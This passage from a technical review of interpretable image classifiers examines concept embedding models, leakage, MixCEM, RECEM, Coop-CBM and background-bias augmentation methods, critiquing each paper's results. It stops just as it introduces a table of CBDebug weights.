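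The XOR result shows that some of that accuracy came from inter-concept leakage. The concepts are complete, but the label predictor is linear, so it can only add up one contribution from each embedding. Suppose each embedding depends only on its own coordinate. The first then contributes u when its coordinate is low and u′ when it is high, and the second likewise contributes v or v′. To classify every point correctly, u + v′ and u′ + v must be above a threshold, and u + v and u′ + v′ must be below it. This is impossible because both pairs have the same total, so at least a quarter of the points must be misclassified. A model with 99% accuracy must therefore encode information about one coordinate in the embedding of the other. Because the two concepts are independent in the data, this is inter-concept leakage.

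The result was similar on CUB when the researchers kept only 28 of the 112 concepts. The embedding model's accuracy was 76.8%, almost the same as with the full list, whereas Marcou and colleagues found that hard models lose much of their accuracy with a similarly short list. Since removing three quarters of the concept labels hardly affects the embedding model's accuracy, the model evidently gets much of its information about the species in some other way.

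Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict the 84 omitted concepts from the embeddings. The classifiers were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% when using a hybrid model's units, and the researchers took this as evidence that the embeddings were more interpretable. But CUB's concept labels are fixed by species, so any representation that identifies the species can predict all of them.

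### The concept alignment score

Concept accuracy tests only p, and the label predictor uses the whole vector. To evaluate the vectors, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept alignment score, which measures whether images with similar embeddings have the same concept label. For each concept, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the concept's embedding for every test image.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters with k-medoids, a method that centres each cluster on one of the images.
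3. Compute the homogeneity of the clusters, 1 − H(C|Π)/H(C). Here H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept's label, and H(C|Π) is the uncertainty that remains once the image's cluster is known.
4. Repeat with 2 clusters, 52, 102 and so on, up to the number of test images, and average the results.

The final score is the average over all concepts. Suppose half of 100 birds have red wings, so H(C) is 1 bit. If one cluster of 50 contains 45 red-winged birds and the other contains 5, then 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the homogeneity is 0.53. The homogeneity would be 1 if the clusters separated the birds perfectly and 0 if each cluster were half red-winged.

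A low score means that the vector does not clearly separate images with the concept from images without it. In Dot, for example, the hybrid model scored 72.7% and the embedding model 96.0%. The score cannot detect extra information in the vector. If an embedding separates red-winged birds from the rest and then groups them by species, every cluster can still be pure, so the homogeneity can be 1 despite severe task leakage. A vector can also score well without representing the concept, because homogeneity is always 1 when each image has its own cluster.

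On CUB, a representation can score well without containing anything specific to the concept. The embedding model scored 86.1%, the hard model 81.2% and the soft model 80.8%, while an ordinary classifier trained without concept labels scored 82.1%. *Concept Embedding Models* suggests in its appendix that the classifier scored well because many CUB concepts occur only in certain species, so clusters that follow the species are also pure in those concepts. On CelebA, where the concepts are spread evenly over the classes, the ordinary classifier scored lowest, at 71.7%, compared with 79.5% for the embedding model.

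Because the score is computed for one concept at a time, it also doesn't detect information about a concept in the embeddings of other concepts. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) proposes a niche impurity score, which measures how well a concept can be predicted after removing the representations most closely tied to it. The two kinds of measure can disagree. Cai and colleagues report that their embedding model improved on alignment but had an inflated score on a related impurity measure, which they attribute to correlations between the concepts in the data.

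### Leakage poisoning

None of these tests used images that differed in kind from the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied interventions on such images, mainly test pictures in which up to 10% of the colour values had been set to their minimum or maximum. Interventions ought to be especially useful here, because an expert can often still recognise the concepts in a noisy X-ray.

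On CUB, the noise cut the accuracy of a model with soft scores from 71.0% to 14.4%, but correcting every concept raised it to 98.0% on both clean and noisy images. Correction replaces every score with its true value, 0 or 1, so nothing from the image reaches the label predictor.

Two other models show how a side channel changes this. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model takes a trained classifier and finds a direction in its features for each concept. A residual version adds a direct connection from the features to the class. With all the CUB concepts corrected, the plain version was right on 83.5% of clean images and 83.8% of noisy ones. The residual version was right on 88.1% of clean images but only 50.3% of noisy ones, which were unlike the images used in training.

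Concept embeddings have the same weakness, because c⁺ is computed from the noisy image. Suppose c⁺ for "red wing" was near (2, 0) throughout training and noise moves it to (0.3, 4). Setting p to 1 passes (0.3, 4) to the label predictor, which was not trained on such vectors and may predict the wrong label. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues projected the embeddings of CUB images onto a plane, the clean and noisy images formed separate groups, even after they set every concept to its true value. The researchers call this effect leakage poisoning.

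They also proposed a minimum standard for interventions. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts. They approximated this predictor with a small network. On noisy images, models with embeddings or side channels were often less accurate than this network, even though they also had access to the image.

Rounding the scores or removing the vectors would prevent the poisoning, but it would also reduce accuracy again when the concept set is incomplete. The embedding has to carry extra information for images similar to the training data, yet still work without that information for other images.

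### MixCEM: letting the model drop the extra information

The researchers' answer is MixCEM, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model. It divides each vector into a global part, which is the same for every image, and a residual, which depends on the image x:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x)

The formula for c⁻ has the same form. The uncertainty of the concept score, in bits, is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 when p is 0.5. The factor 1 − H(p) gates the residual. This relies on the observation that concept scores become much less certain on noisy images.

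Suppose the global part is (2, 0) and the residual is (0.4, −0.6). At p = 0.99, the gate lets through 92% of the residual, and c⁺ is about (2.37, −0.55). At p = 0.6, it lets through 3%, and c⁺ is about (2.01, −0.02). MixCEM then mixes c⁺ and c⁻ as before. If the user sets p to 1 on an image the model was uncertain about, the label predictor receives almost exactly the global vector, which it was trained on.

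The gate works only if the label predictor is accurate without residuals, so the training loss has a third term. This term is the task loss when the model predicts from the global vectors alone, using the true concept labels to choose between c̄⁺ and c̄⁻. Training also removes residuals at random, and at test time the model averages its predictions over 50 random removals. Finally, Platt scaling adjusts the concept scores to reflect the model's actual uncertainty, because an overconfident score would leave the gate open on a noisy image.

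On ordinary test images, MixCEM gave up little accuracy. The incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2 keep 22 and 9 concepts.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Soft scores | Concept embeddings | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.2% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| CUB, incomplete | 71.4% | 56.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| AwA2 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| AwA2, incomplete | 89.3% | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% |
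| CelebA | 25.4% | 24.2% | 34.9% | 35.6% |

The differences were larger when users corrected the models' concept predictions on noisy images. On the incomplete version of AwA2, MixCEM's accuracy was up to about 48 points higher than the original embedding model's, and up to 41 points higher than that of IntCEM, a variant trained with longer simulated sequences of interventions. MixCEM also did better on blurred, rotated and shrunken images, and when models trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographed house numbers.

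Without corrections, the gain was modest. At 5% noise on incomplete CUB, MixCEM classified 29.7% of images correctly and the original model 24.1%, both far below their accuracy on clean images. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard for interventions, but fell short on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose concept labels came from another AI model, and briefly on CelebA. The researchers suspect that unreliable concept labels caused this. They also note that MixCEM cannot fully block the poisoning when an image is too degraded for the expert to recognise a concept and correct it.

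When they set the weight of the concept loss to zero on incomplete CUB, MixCEM's concept predictions got worse, but its accuracy still rose strongly as they corrected concepts. This weakens the usual argument that a good response to interventions proves that a model has learned its concepts. Accuracy still rose because the third loss term uses the true concept labels to choose the global vectors, so the label predictor learns what to do with a correct concept label even if the model predicts that label poorly from an image.

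MixCEM was less successful against misleading backgrounds. On TravelingBirds, the dataset with reshuffled scenery, it did best when the list of concepts was incomplete, and after all corrections it was more than 10 points ahead of IntCEM. But with the complete list and no corrections, soft, hybrid and ProbCBM models all did better on the new scenes. ProbCBM, like MixCEM, uses vectors that are the same for every image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant representations keep a model from relying on the background. This could explain the results of the soft model and ProbCBM, but not those of the hybrid model, which has an unrestricted side channel.

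The gate responds to uncertainty about a concept, so it can fail to remove irrelevant information. A sharp photograph of a red-winged bird in front of the wrong scenery may leave no uncertainty about the wing. The gate then lets the residual through almost intact, including anything it has picked up from the background.

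## RECEM: splitting off irrelevant features and aligning each concept across images

RECEM (Reliability-Enhanced Concept Embedding Model), by Cai and colleagues, is meant to keep background information out of the embeddings, whereas MixCEM limits what an embedding passes on. RECEM has the same architecture as the original concept embedding model, with two vectors and a score for each concept, but is trained with three additional losses.

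### Two faults in concept embeddings

Cai and colleagues began by comparing an ordinary concept embedding model's embeddings of CUB test photographs with its embeddings of the same birds on the new backgrounds of TravelingBirds. Only the background differs, so the embedding for "red wing" should stay the same. They also compared the embeddings of one concept across different photographs.

Both comparisons used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (2, 0) and (1, 2) have a similarity of 0.45. The similarities varied widely in both comparisons, and six more concepts picked at random showed the same variation between photographs.

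To explain the sensitivity to backgrounds, Cai and colleagues divide the image features h into r, which describes the concepts, and z, which describes everything else. An ideal embedding would depend only on r. But if most red-winged birds in the training data appear in marshes, the scenery helps predict "red wing", and a model can lower its concept loss by encoding part of z. Its concept score then becomes less reliable when the birds appear elsewhere. The variation between photographs can occur without irrelevant features, because the model could give two red-winged birds different vectors even if h contained only r.

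That variation can be useful or harmful, depending on what it contains. *Concept Embedding Models* presented the grouping of embeddings by species as a strength. Cai and colleagues state, in an inequality they don't prove, that the label predictor makes more errors with the actual embeddings than it would with each concept's mean embedding. This can't be true in general, because when the concept set is incomplete, the differences between embeddings of the same concept can hold the missing information.

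### Splitting off the irrelevant features

RECEM has a second encoder, a single linear layer that turns h into a vector ẑ for the irrelevant features. On CUB, ẑ has 1,792 numbers, as many as all the concept embeddings together. During training, the model assembles the "true" embeddings, C̃, by taking c⁺ for every concept labeled 1 and c⁻ for every concept labeled 0. Three penalties then influence what information ẑ and the embeddings contain.

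One penalty removes information about the species from ẑ. A classifier tries to predict the species from ẑ through a gradient reversal layer, which passes ẑ on unchanged but multiplies the gradient flowing back to the second encoder by −λ. The classifier therefore learns to recognise the species, while the second encoder learns to produce a ẑ that makes the classifier less accurate. If a larger first number in ẑ would make the correct species more probable, training makes that number smaller. With 200 equally common species, the second encoder has succeeded once the classifier's cross-entropy is about 5.3, the value for pure guessing.

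Another penalty uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to push ẑ and the embeddings towards statistical independence. HSIC measures whether images that are similar in one respect also tend to be similar in another. Suppose a batch has four photographs, two taken in marshes and two in forests. The scenery similarity of two photographs is 1 if their scenery matches and 0 otherwise, and wing-colour similarity is defined the same way. Subtracting the average similarity leaves ½ or −½ for each of the 16 pairs, counting both orders and each photograph paired with itself. HSIC is the sum of each pair's scenery value times its wing-colour value, divided by (n − 1)², which is 9 for n = 4 photographs.

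- Both marsh birds have red wings and both forest birds have brown ones: every product is ¼, so HSIC is 4/9, or 0.44.
- Each kind of scenery has one red-winged and one brown-winged bird: the products cancel out, so HSIC is 0.

RECEM does this calculation with ẑ and C̃ instead of scenery and wing colour. The penalty weight β starts at 0 and grows during training.

The reconstruction loss keeps the model from discarding information. A decoder, also a single linear layer, rebuilds h from C̃ and ẑ, and the loss is the total absolute difference between the result and h. Anything in h must therefore end up in the embeddings, in ẑ or in both.

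| Penalty | Weight | Effect on ẑ | Effect on the concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | 0.05 | removes what identifies the species | none directly |
| HSIC | 0.05 × β | removes what the embeddings also hold | removes what ẑ also holds |
| Reconstruction | 1 | adds what the embeddings lack | adds what ẑ lacks |

Gradient reversal removes information about the species from ẑ, but reconstruction requires the model to keep it, so it has to go into the concept embeddings. Cai and colleagues write that the signals for classification are "forced into" the embeddings and count this as a success, which would be right if everything that identifies a species were part of a concept.

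Many nuisance features break this assumption. The exposure of a photograph reveals little about the species, so it can stay in ẑ, and HSIC then keeps it out of the embeddings. An unlabelled marking helps identify the species, so the penalties move it out of ẑ and into the embeddings, where it is leakage. The same happens to the marsh behind a marsh bird, to the extent that scenery predicts the species in the training data. RECEM thus separates features by whether they predict the class, and the background can end up in either ẑ or the embeddings.

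In the earlier example with two species, "red wing" carries only 0.19 of the 1 bit that identifies the species. If h keeps the whole bit, ẑ has none of it, and the reconstruction is perfect, then the embedding must carry the whole bit, 0.81 bits of which are leakage, unless the species can be identified only from ẑ and the embedding together.

The penalties also don't guarantee that irrelevant features leave the embeddings. If ẑ is 0 for every image, the classifier can only guess, ẑ is independent of everything, and the decoder can still rebuild h because the embeddings can hold all the information in it. This would satisfy all three penalties while leaving every background in the embeddings. Experiments would have to show whether training ends up near such a solution.

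### Concept Mixup

The remaining loss deals with the variation between photographs. Augmentation usually means altering the training images, but Concept Mixup alters the embeddings instead. For every concept with the label 1, it moves the vector c⁺ towards c̄⁺, the average of c⁺ over all images that show the concept:

ċ = β c̄⁺ + (1 − β) c⁺

With β = 0.5, an embedding of (3, 1) and a mean of (2, 2) give (2.5, 1.5). The embeddings of absent concepts do not change. The label predictor then predicts the species from the altered set of embeddings, and RECEM adds 0.1 times the resulting task loss to the ordinary task loss. The same β also controls HSIC.

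Mixup works through the label predictor, and no term directly penalises an embedding's distance from the mean. Halving that distance also halves its effect on the prediction, so the model gains less from encoding anything specific to one image. But for any β below 1, mixup makes the differences between images smaller without reducing the information they contain. Since c⁺ = (ċ − β c̄⁺)/(1 − β), anyone who knows the mean can get (3, 1) back from (2.5, 1.5).

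At β = 1, every image that shows a concept gives the label predictor the same vector for it. If c⁻ were constant too, the embedding would be p c̄⁺ + (1 − p) c̄⁻, and a linear label predictor with weights w would turn it into

w·c̄⁻ + p w·(c̄⁺ − c̄⁻)

This is a constant plus the concept score times a single number, which is what a linear label predictor computes from soft scores. The embedding would lose its advantage, because the model could no longer solve XOR or make up for missing concepts, except through information that leaked into p.

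RECEM falls well short of that. Mixup leaves c⁻ specific to each image, and most concepts are absent from any one photograph, since a bird usually has only one of the many listed wing colours. The ordinary task loss, which has ten times the weight, still uses the unaltered embeddings, and so does the model at test time. A high β therefore mainly trains the label predictor to work without image-specific content, much like the third term in MixCEM's loss.

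Cai and colleagues found that validation accuracy first rose with β and then fell slightly. They suspect that a large β interferes with convergence, but a loss of useful image-specific information would produce the same pattern. Raising the weight of the mixup loss from 0.1 to 0.5 cut RECEM's accuracy on CUB from 79.8% to 78.7%, slightly below that of the original embedding model.

### Accuracy on old and new backgrounds

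Cai and colleagues trained every model with the same image network, ResNet-34, and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows task accuracy in per cent, with confidence intervals. To test the models on new scenery, they used the ones trained on ordinary CUB photographs and showed them birds pasted onto random scenes. The last column is the difference between the two CUB results, in percentage points.

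| Model | CelebA | AwA2 | CUB | CUB, new scenery | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores | 34.0 ± 0.9 | 89.9 ± 1.0 | 72.5 ± 0.5 | 56.2 ± 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Soft scores | 33.8 ± 2.2 | 90.1 ± 1.0 | 74.2 ± 0.6 | 59.0 ± 0.5 | 15.2 |
| ProbCBM | 34.5 ± 0.9 | 90.5 ± 0.3 | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 60.2 ± 0.8 | 16.0 |
| Concept embeddings | 41.7 ± 1.4 | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 79.0 ± 0.5 | 60.2 ± 0.4 | 18.8 |
| RECEM | 50.1 ± 0.9 | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 64.1 ± 1.4 | 15.7 |

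On ordinary CUB photographs, RECEM slightly outperforms the embedding model, but the intervals overlap. On new scenes, RECEM leads by four points and the intervals are clearly separated. A second set of new scenes gave almost the same result, 64.0% against 60.0%. On black backgrounds, RECEM reached 65.0% and the embedding model 62.1%, but the embedding model's interval of ±3.3 is too wide to rule out a tie.

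RECEM is the most accurate model on new scenery, but it still loses nearly 16 points, about as much as models with one number per concept. With the original embeddings, the loss is almost 19 points. RECEM therefore seems to remove the extra sensitivity that came with the embeddings but leave the sensitivity that simpler models also have.

This test was also milder than the original by Koh and colleagues, because Cai and colleagues trained on natural photographs, where scenery is a weaker clue to the species.

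They also report that RECEM's embeddings have a higher cosine similarity before and after a change of background. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the same vector to two embeddings can raise their cosine similarity without changing the difference between them. For example, adding (10, 10) to (2, 0) and (1, 2) raises their similarity from 0.45 to 0.99, but a linear label predictor can use the difference just as well as before. Mixup encourages embeddings to share a direction, so it could raise the similarity even if the background influences them as much as before.

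The largest gain is on CelebA, whose classes are combinations of six attributes. RECEM predicts the attributes with 88.6% accuracy and the embedding model with 87.2%. If errors on the six attributes were independent, RECEM would get all six right about 48% of the time and the embedding model about 44%. Better concept predictions could therefore explain roughly half of the eight-point gain. Even that may be an overestimate, since a version of RECEM with only the gradient reversal and HSIC penalties predicted concepts almost as accurately as the full model (88.5%) but reached a task accuracy of only 43.5%. Either the full model's concept errors tend to fall on the same images, or its label predictor uses information that the concept scores do not show.

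### Alignment and interventions

RECEM also scored higher than the embedding model on concept alignment, which measures whether images with similar embeddings share a concept label. It scored 93.2 against 86.1 on CUB, 84.4 against 79.5 on CelebA and 95.7 against 94.9 on AwA2. Mixup makes this gain likely because it favours embeddings that cluster around the mean of their concept. Embeddings that identify the species would also score well on CUB.

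The embedding model's scores on CUB and CelebA match those in *Concept Embedding Models* to one decimal place, although the CelebA task there had 256 classes. The scores may come from that paper rather than from new training runs. If so, differences in the set-up also affect the comparison.

When Cai and colleagues corrected concepts, RECEM stayed ahead of the other models on CUB, CelebA and the incomplete version of CelebA. Its accuracy came close to 100% on CUB and CelebA once most concepts were corrected. They take this as a sign of more reliable concepts, but mixup offers a simpler explanation. For every concept present in a training image, mixup gives the label predictor c⁺, moved towards the mean, regardless of the concept score. An intervention that sets p to 1 also selects c⁺, so mixup trains the label predictor to handle corrected concepts. Cai and colleagues did not test interventions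 on new backgrounds, where irrelevant information in c⁺ would do the most damage.

### Which loss makes the difference

Cai and colleagues also retrained RECEM without one or two of its losses. The table lists their results by the losses that remained. "Separation" stands for gradient reversal and HSIC, which they always removed together.

| Additional losses | CUB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
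| None (concept embeddings) | 79.0 ± 0.5 | 41.7 ± 1.4 | 90.7 ± 0.3 |
| Separation | 78.9 ± 0.5 | 43.5 ± 0.7 | 90.0 ± 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 79.2 ± 0.5 | 45.3 ± 0.8 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| Mixup | 79.5 ± 0.5 | 46.7 ± 0.4 | 90.6 ± 0.1 |
| Separation, reconstruction | 79.2 ± 0.5 | 45.3 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 0.1 |
| Separation, mixup | 79.5 ± 0.5 | 46.9 ± 0.1 | 90.5 ± 0.1 |
| Reconstruction, mixup | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 46.8 ± 1.8 | 90.6 ± 0.1 |
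| All three (RECEM) | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 50.1 ± 0.9 | 91.4 ± 0.1 |

On CUB, five of the six reduced versions have intervals that overlap with the full model's. The interval for the version with separation alone falls just outside. Cai and colleagues describe the drop from 79.8% to 79.2% when mixup is removed as significant, but the intervals do not support that.

On CelebA, mixup alone provides five of the eight points that RECEM gains, and separation alone provides less than two, with an interval that overlaps with the original model's. The last three points appear only when all three losses are used together. Adding separation to reconstruction changes nothing on CUB or CelebA. On AwA2, no version with one or two of the losses beats the original model, and two are worse, so the small gain there also depends on the full combination.

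For the new backgrounds, Cai and colleagues report results only for the complete RECEM, so the four-point gain there could come from separating the irrelevant features, from mixup or from both. They also never removed gradient reversal while keeping HSIC, so it is unclear from the results whether pushing class information out of ẑ helps or harms the concepts.

### Signs of class information in the embeddings

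In an appendix, Cai and colleagues measured leakage with the oracle impurity score from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. For each pair of concepts, a small network predicts the second concept's label from the first concept's representation, and a baseline predicts it from the first concept's true label. The score combines the differences in their performance over all pairs and ranges from 0, meaning no difference, to 1.

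Suppose two concepts are independent, so their true labels predict each other no better than chance, which is 0.5 on the ranking measure that the score uses. If each concept's embedding predicts the other concept at 0.8, both differences from that baseline are 0.3, and the score is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. If the concepts were correlated and their true labels also predicted each other at 0.8, the differences and the score would be 0.

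| Oracle impurity score (lower is better) | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | 43.5 ± 2.3 | 41.0 ± 4.2 |
| RECEM | 56.5 ± 0.3 | 28.0 ± 8.2 |

RECEM does much worse than the original model on CUB. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the score, which they say assumes independent concepts, whereas CUB has many related ones, such as black backs and black underparts. But the score's baseline is meant to account for such relations. *Towards Robust Metrics* tested the score on five correlated concepts with handmade representations. A representation in which each concept encoded only itself scored 4.7%, and one in which each concept also encoded all the others scored 22.6%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also describes the score as free of unrealistic assumptions about independence. Both models in the table were trained on the same correlated concepts, so the correlations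 alone do not explain why RECEM did worse.

An increase in class information is a more likely explanation for RECEM's higher score on CUB than a loss of information that the representation should have. The species determines every concept label on CUB, so class information in the embedding for "red wing" would also be information about every other concept. Missing information also raises the score, but it is an unlikely cause here because RECEM's concept accuracy and alignment both improved.

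On CelebA the score fell, which is evidence against the idea that RECEM always adds leakage. The concept set there is complete, so the model can move all class information into the embeddings and still keep each attribute's information in its own embedding. Cai and colleagues did not compute the score for the version with an incomplete concept set, where leakage is most likely.

Cai and colleagues also applied the separation penalties and mixup to hard and soft models. To do this, they replaced the fixed values in the bottleneck with representations from an embedding space, which they acknowledge makes the models somewhat less interpretable. For the soft model, task accuracy rose from 74.2% to 77.9% on CUB and from 33.8% to 44.3% on CelebA, while concept accuracy rose by half a point or less. For the hard model, task accuracy rose by less than half a point on either dataset. They conclude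 that rigid values prevent the hard model from using the improved features. Leakage would produce the same pattern, since soft representations can hold much more additional class information than hard ones.

An impurity score, whether low or high, does not show whether a model relies on the right part of the image. Raman and colleagues found that the score could not distinguish models that relied heavily on the wrong region from models that relied on it only slightly. It can, however, detect a background that reveals the class. In another experiment from *Towards Robust Metrics*, the training images showed simple shapes, and three quarters of them had a background colour specific to their class. On images without this colour scheme, a model trained on them still predicted the concepts well but predicted the classes badly, even though the concepts fully determined the classes. Its impurity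 scores were also higher than those of a model trained on the original images. Gradient reversal would push this kind of background information towards the concepts.

### Coop-CBM and the orthogonality loss

Other researchers have tried to clean up concept representations by pushing those of different concepts apart. Cai and colleagues object that this treats concepts as independent, even though some tend to occur together, as a black head and a black back often do in birds. One method they criticise is part of Coop-CBM, a joint concept bottleneck model with two added losses, introduced in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023).

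The concept orthogonal loss acts on the features just before the concept outputs, where each image has a single vector. For each concept, it compares pairs of images in a training batch. The loss falls as the cosine similarity of their vectors approaches 1 if the images have the same label for the concept, or 0 if their labels differ. "Orthogonal" therefore refers to the vectors of images that differ in a concept, not to the concepts themselves.

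This leads to conflicts. If two birds have brown wings but one has a black head and the other a white head, the wing concept pulls their vectors together while the head concept pushes them towards a right angle. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge this conflict and say they assume every concept must be orthogonal. They think the network handles this by learning many specialised features, each for some combination of concepts, and adding them up in the last layer.

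In a test of the effect of related concepts, duplicating between 10% and 100% of the concepts lowered task accuracy on CUB by less than a point, from 84.1% to between 83.2% and 83.9%. But a duplicate always has the same label as its original, so the two never push a pair of images in different directions. The test therefore leaves out the harder case of concepts that usually but not always occur together, such as black heads and black backs. *Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models* (2026) extends the complaint about independence to existing concept embedding models in general. It instead uses a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another separately from how each is distributed.

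The other loss in Coop-CBM trains the same features to predict the species directly through an extra output, though the final prediction still uses only the concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou want the concept predictions to include "soft" information about the task, which is close to wanting task leakage. With only a tenth of the concepts on CUB, Coop-CBM with both losses reached 82.4% accuracy, the same as an ordinary classifier within the margin of error. An independently trained model, whose encoder never receives the task loss, reached 33.6%.

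They did check for leakage by rounding the concept scores at test time, and accuracy hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 84.1%. But they used the full list of concepts, which can identify the species even with hard values, so the short list would have been a better test. They also report an oracle impurity score of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary joint model. This comparison includes both new losses, so it does not isolate the effect of orthogonality.

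In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Coop-CBM matched the embedding model's task accuracy on CUB, at 79.1%, but its concept accuracy was more than six points lower, at 89.9%. It also had the largest drop on new scenery, to 59.5%.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou ran a harder test of backgrounds. They cut out the CUB birds and placed them on plain colours, using the colour assigned to the bird's species with a probability of 80% in training and 30% in the shifted test. Coop-CBM with both losses fell from 85.8% to 36.2%, the embedding model from 84.0% to 34.0%, and an ordinary classifier from 86.9% to 27.7%. The intervals of the two concept-based models overlap. RECEM's 64% comes from a test whose training data had no such link between colour and species. If it had, colour would help identify the species, and gradient reversal would tend to move colour information out of ẑ and into the concept embeddings.

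## Altering training images while keeping their concepts

Most augmentation alters the training images themselves, unlike the Concept Mixup of Cai and colleagues. The principle is that a concept's representation should stay the same if a change to the image leaves the concept true. For example, flipping a photograph of a red-winged bird or replacing the marsh behind the bird with a forest leaves its wings red.

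Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set under their original labels. A consistency loss penalises differences between a concept's representation ĉ in the original image x and in the altered image x′, for example by adding ‖ĉ(x) − ĉ(x′)‖² to the training loss. Augmentation pushes the concept score towards the same label for both images, but the concept's embedding can still differ between them in ways that do not affect the score. A consistency loss penalises those differences too.

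A bottleneck does not provide this stability by itself. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on generated images of birds. When they slightly perturbed the generator's input, the concept model changed its class prediction more often than the classifier, although the difference was not statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with only ten everyday classes, neither model's predictions changed much.

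### When the alteration changes the concept

Whether an alteration is safe depends on the concept. Cropping out a bird's tail removes the evidence for "forked tail" but leaves "red wing" intact. A colour shift that turns red feathers orange makes "red wing" false but doesn't affect "forked tail".

CUB's species-wide labels make this worse, because a crop that cuts off a forked tail is still labeled as showing one. The concept encoder can lower its loss on that crop only by inferring the tail from the rest of the bird, so the concept is poorly grounded.

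*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) also warns that common augmentations can hide or alter concepts. In its examples, a model trained with the paper's new loss usually became very uncertain when something covered the object, while other models tended to stay confident that the hidden concept was present.

One remedy is to change the labels along with the image. Srivastava and colleagues crop a training image to the box around one concept and make that concept the only positive label. The model is then not trained to predict concepts that were cropped out, such as a tail, but other concepts can be labeled absent when they are still inside the box.

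In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) add rare concepts to training images. They cut a patch showing a rare concept out of one image, paste it into another where it covers no concept that an object detector has reliably found, and set that concept's label to 1 for the second image. On CUB, this raised accuracy on the worst class from 20.0% to 25.0%. They wanted more training examples of rare concepts and did not aim to remove nuisance features. Pasting a wing into the sky may teach the encoder to detect wings that aren't attached to birds.

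### Swapping backgrounds

*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of image augmentation on concept predictors, covering 70 concepts from two datasets and seven image networks. The predictors are linear detectors added to already trained networks, so there is no bottleneck or label predictor. The concepts are whole objects, such as "cow", rather than attributes.

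A layer of an image network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the picture. A concept detector multiplies each vector by a learned concept vector to predict whether that region shows the concept. Schwalbe and colleagues score the detector by intersection over union, which is the area inside both the detector's outline and the true outline, divided by the area inside at least one of them.

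Researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto various scenes. The table shows how much the score changed, in per cent, compared with arbitrary backgrounds.

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | +8.8 | −19.1 | −17.9 | +0.2 |
| Cat | −1.9 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Bird | +7.1 | −9.0 | −18.7 | −2.0 |
| Car | +10.9 | −17.8 | −27.5 | −6.8 |

The results for cows and cats suggest that the detectors use familiar scenery as evidence. The results for cars do not fit this explanation, since the detectors found cars more easily in fields than on roads. Some scenes are probably harder because they are cluttered, so a drop in performance on a new background does not always mean that the detector learned a false association.

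Schwalbe and colleagues trained detectors on images of objects with randomised backgrounds, which were photographs of scenes, mosaics of several scenes, or AI-generated pictures. The concept vectors changed considerably and the detectors visibly improved. One new background per image was enough for useful results. They argue that any remaining bias may come from the underlying network, because the detector can only combine that network's features.

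### Asking users what the model should ignore

Background swaps require someone to know in advance that the background is the problem. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) introduces CBDebug, which starts from users' judgements of the model's concepts. It is designed for models trained without concept labels, and Enouen and Galhotra tested it on two of these. One, PIP-Net, discovers its own concepts, each a group of similar image patches. The other is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with concepts such as "hooked beak" and "beach", which it scores using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Because "beach" can be a separate concept, a user can see when the model relies on it.

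The main test dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds from CUB pasted onto land or water scenes. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background in the training set. MetaShift contains cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes.

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious. For PIP-Net, they saw the ten patches that activated each concept most strongly; for the post-hoc model, a list of phrases. They agreed on 98% of the PIP-Net concepts on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift, but on only 51% and 45% of the phrases. In a second experiment, the language model GPT-3.5 judged the phrases. Its instructions defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object but may correlate with the class because of bias in the dataset. GPT-3.5 flagged more concepts than the students did.

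Deleting the flagged concepts may not be enough, because other concepts can carry the same information. The model may also have relied on the deleted concepts so heavily that it works poorly without them. CBDebug therefore uses the feedback to change the training data.

The method first records how strongly each training image activates each flagged concept. These activations serve as labels for the unwanted features, so nobody has to annotate the backgrounds by hand. The method then copies the data and shuffles the class labels in the copy, so that the activations no longer predict the class. A classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs of activations and class from real ones. If the classifier gives an image's pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight η/(1 − η). An image of a waterbird on land gets a high weight because its pair looks like a shuffled one.

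The table shows the average weights based on one user's feedback. For comparison, the last column gives the weights that would make class and background fully independent, calculated from the group sizes.

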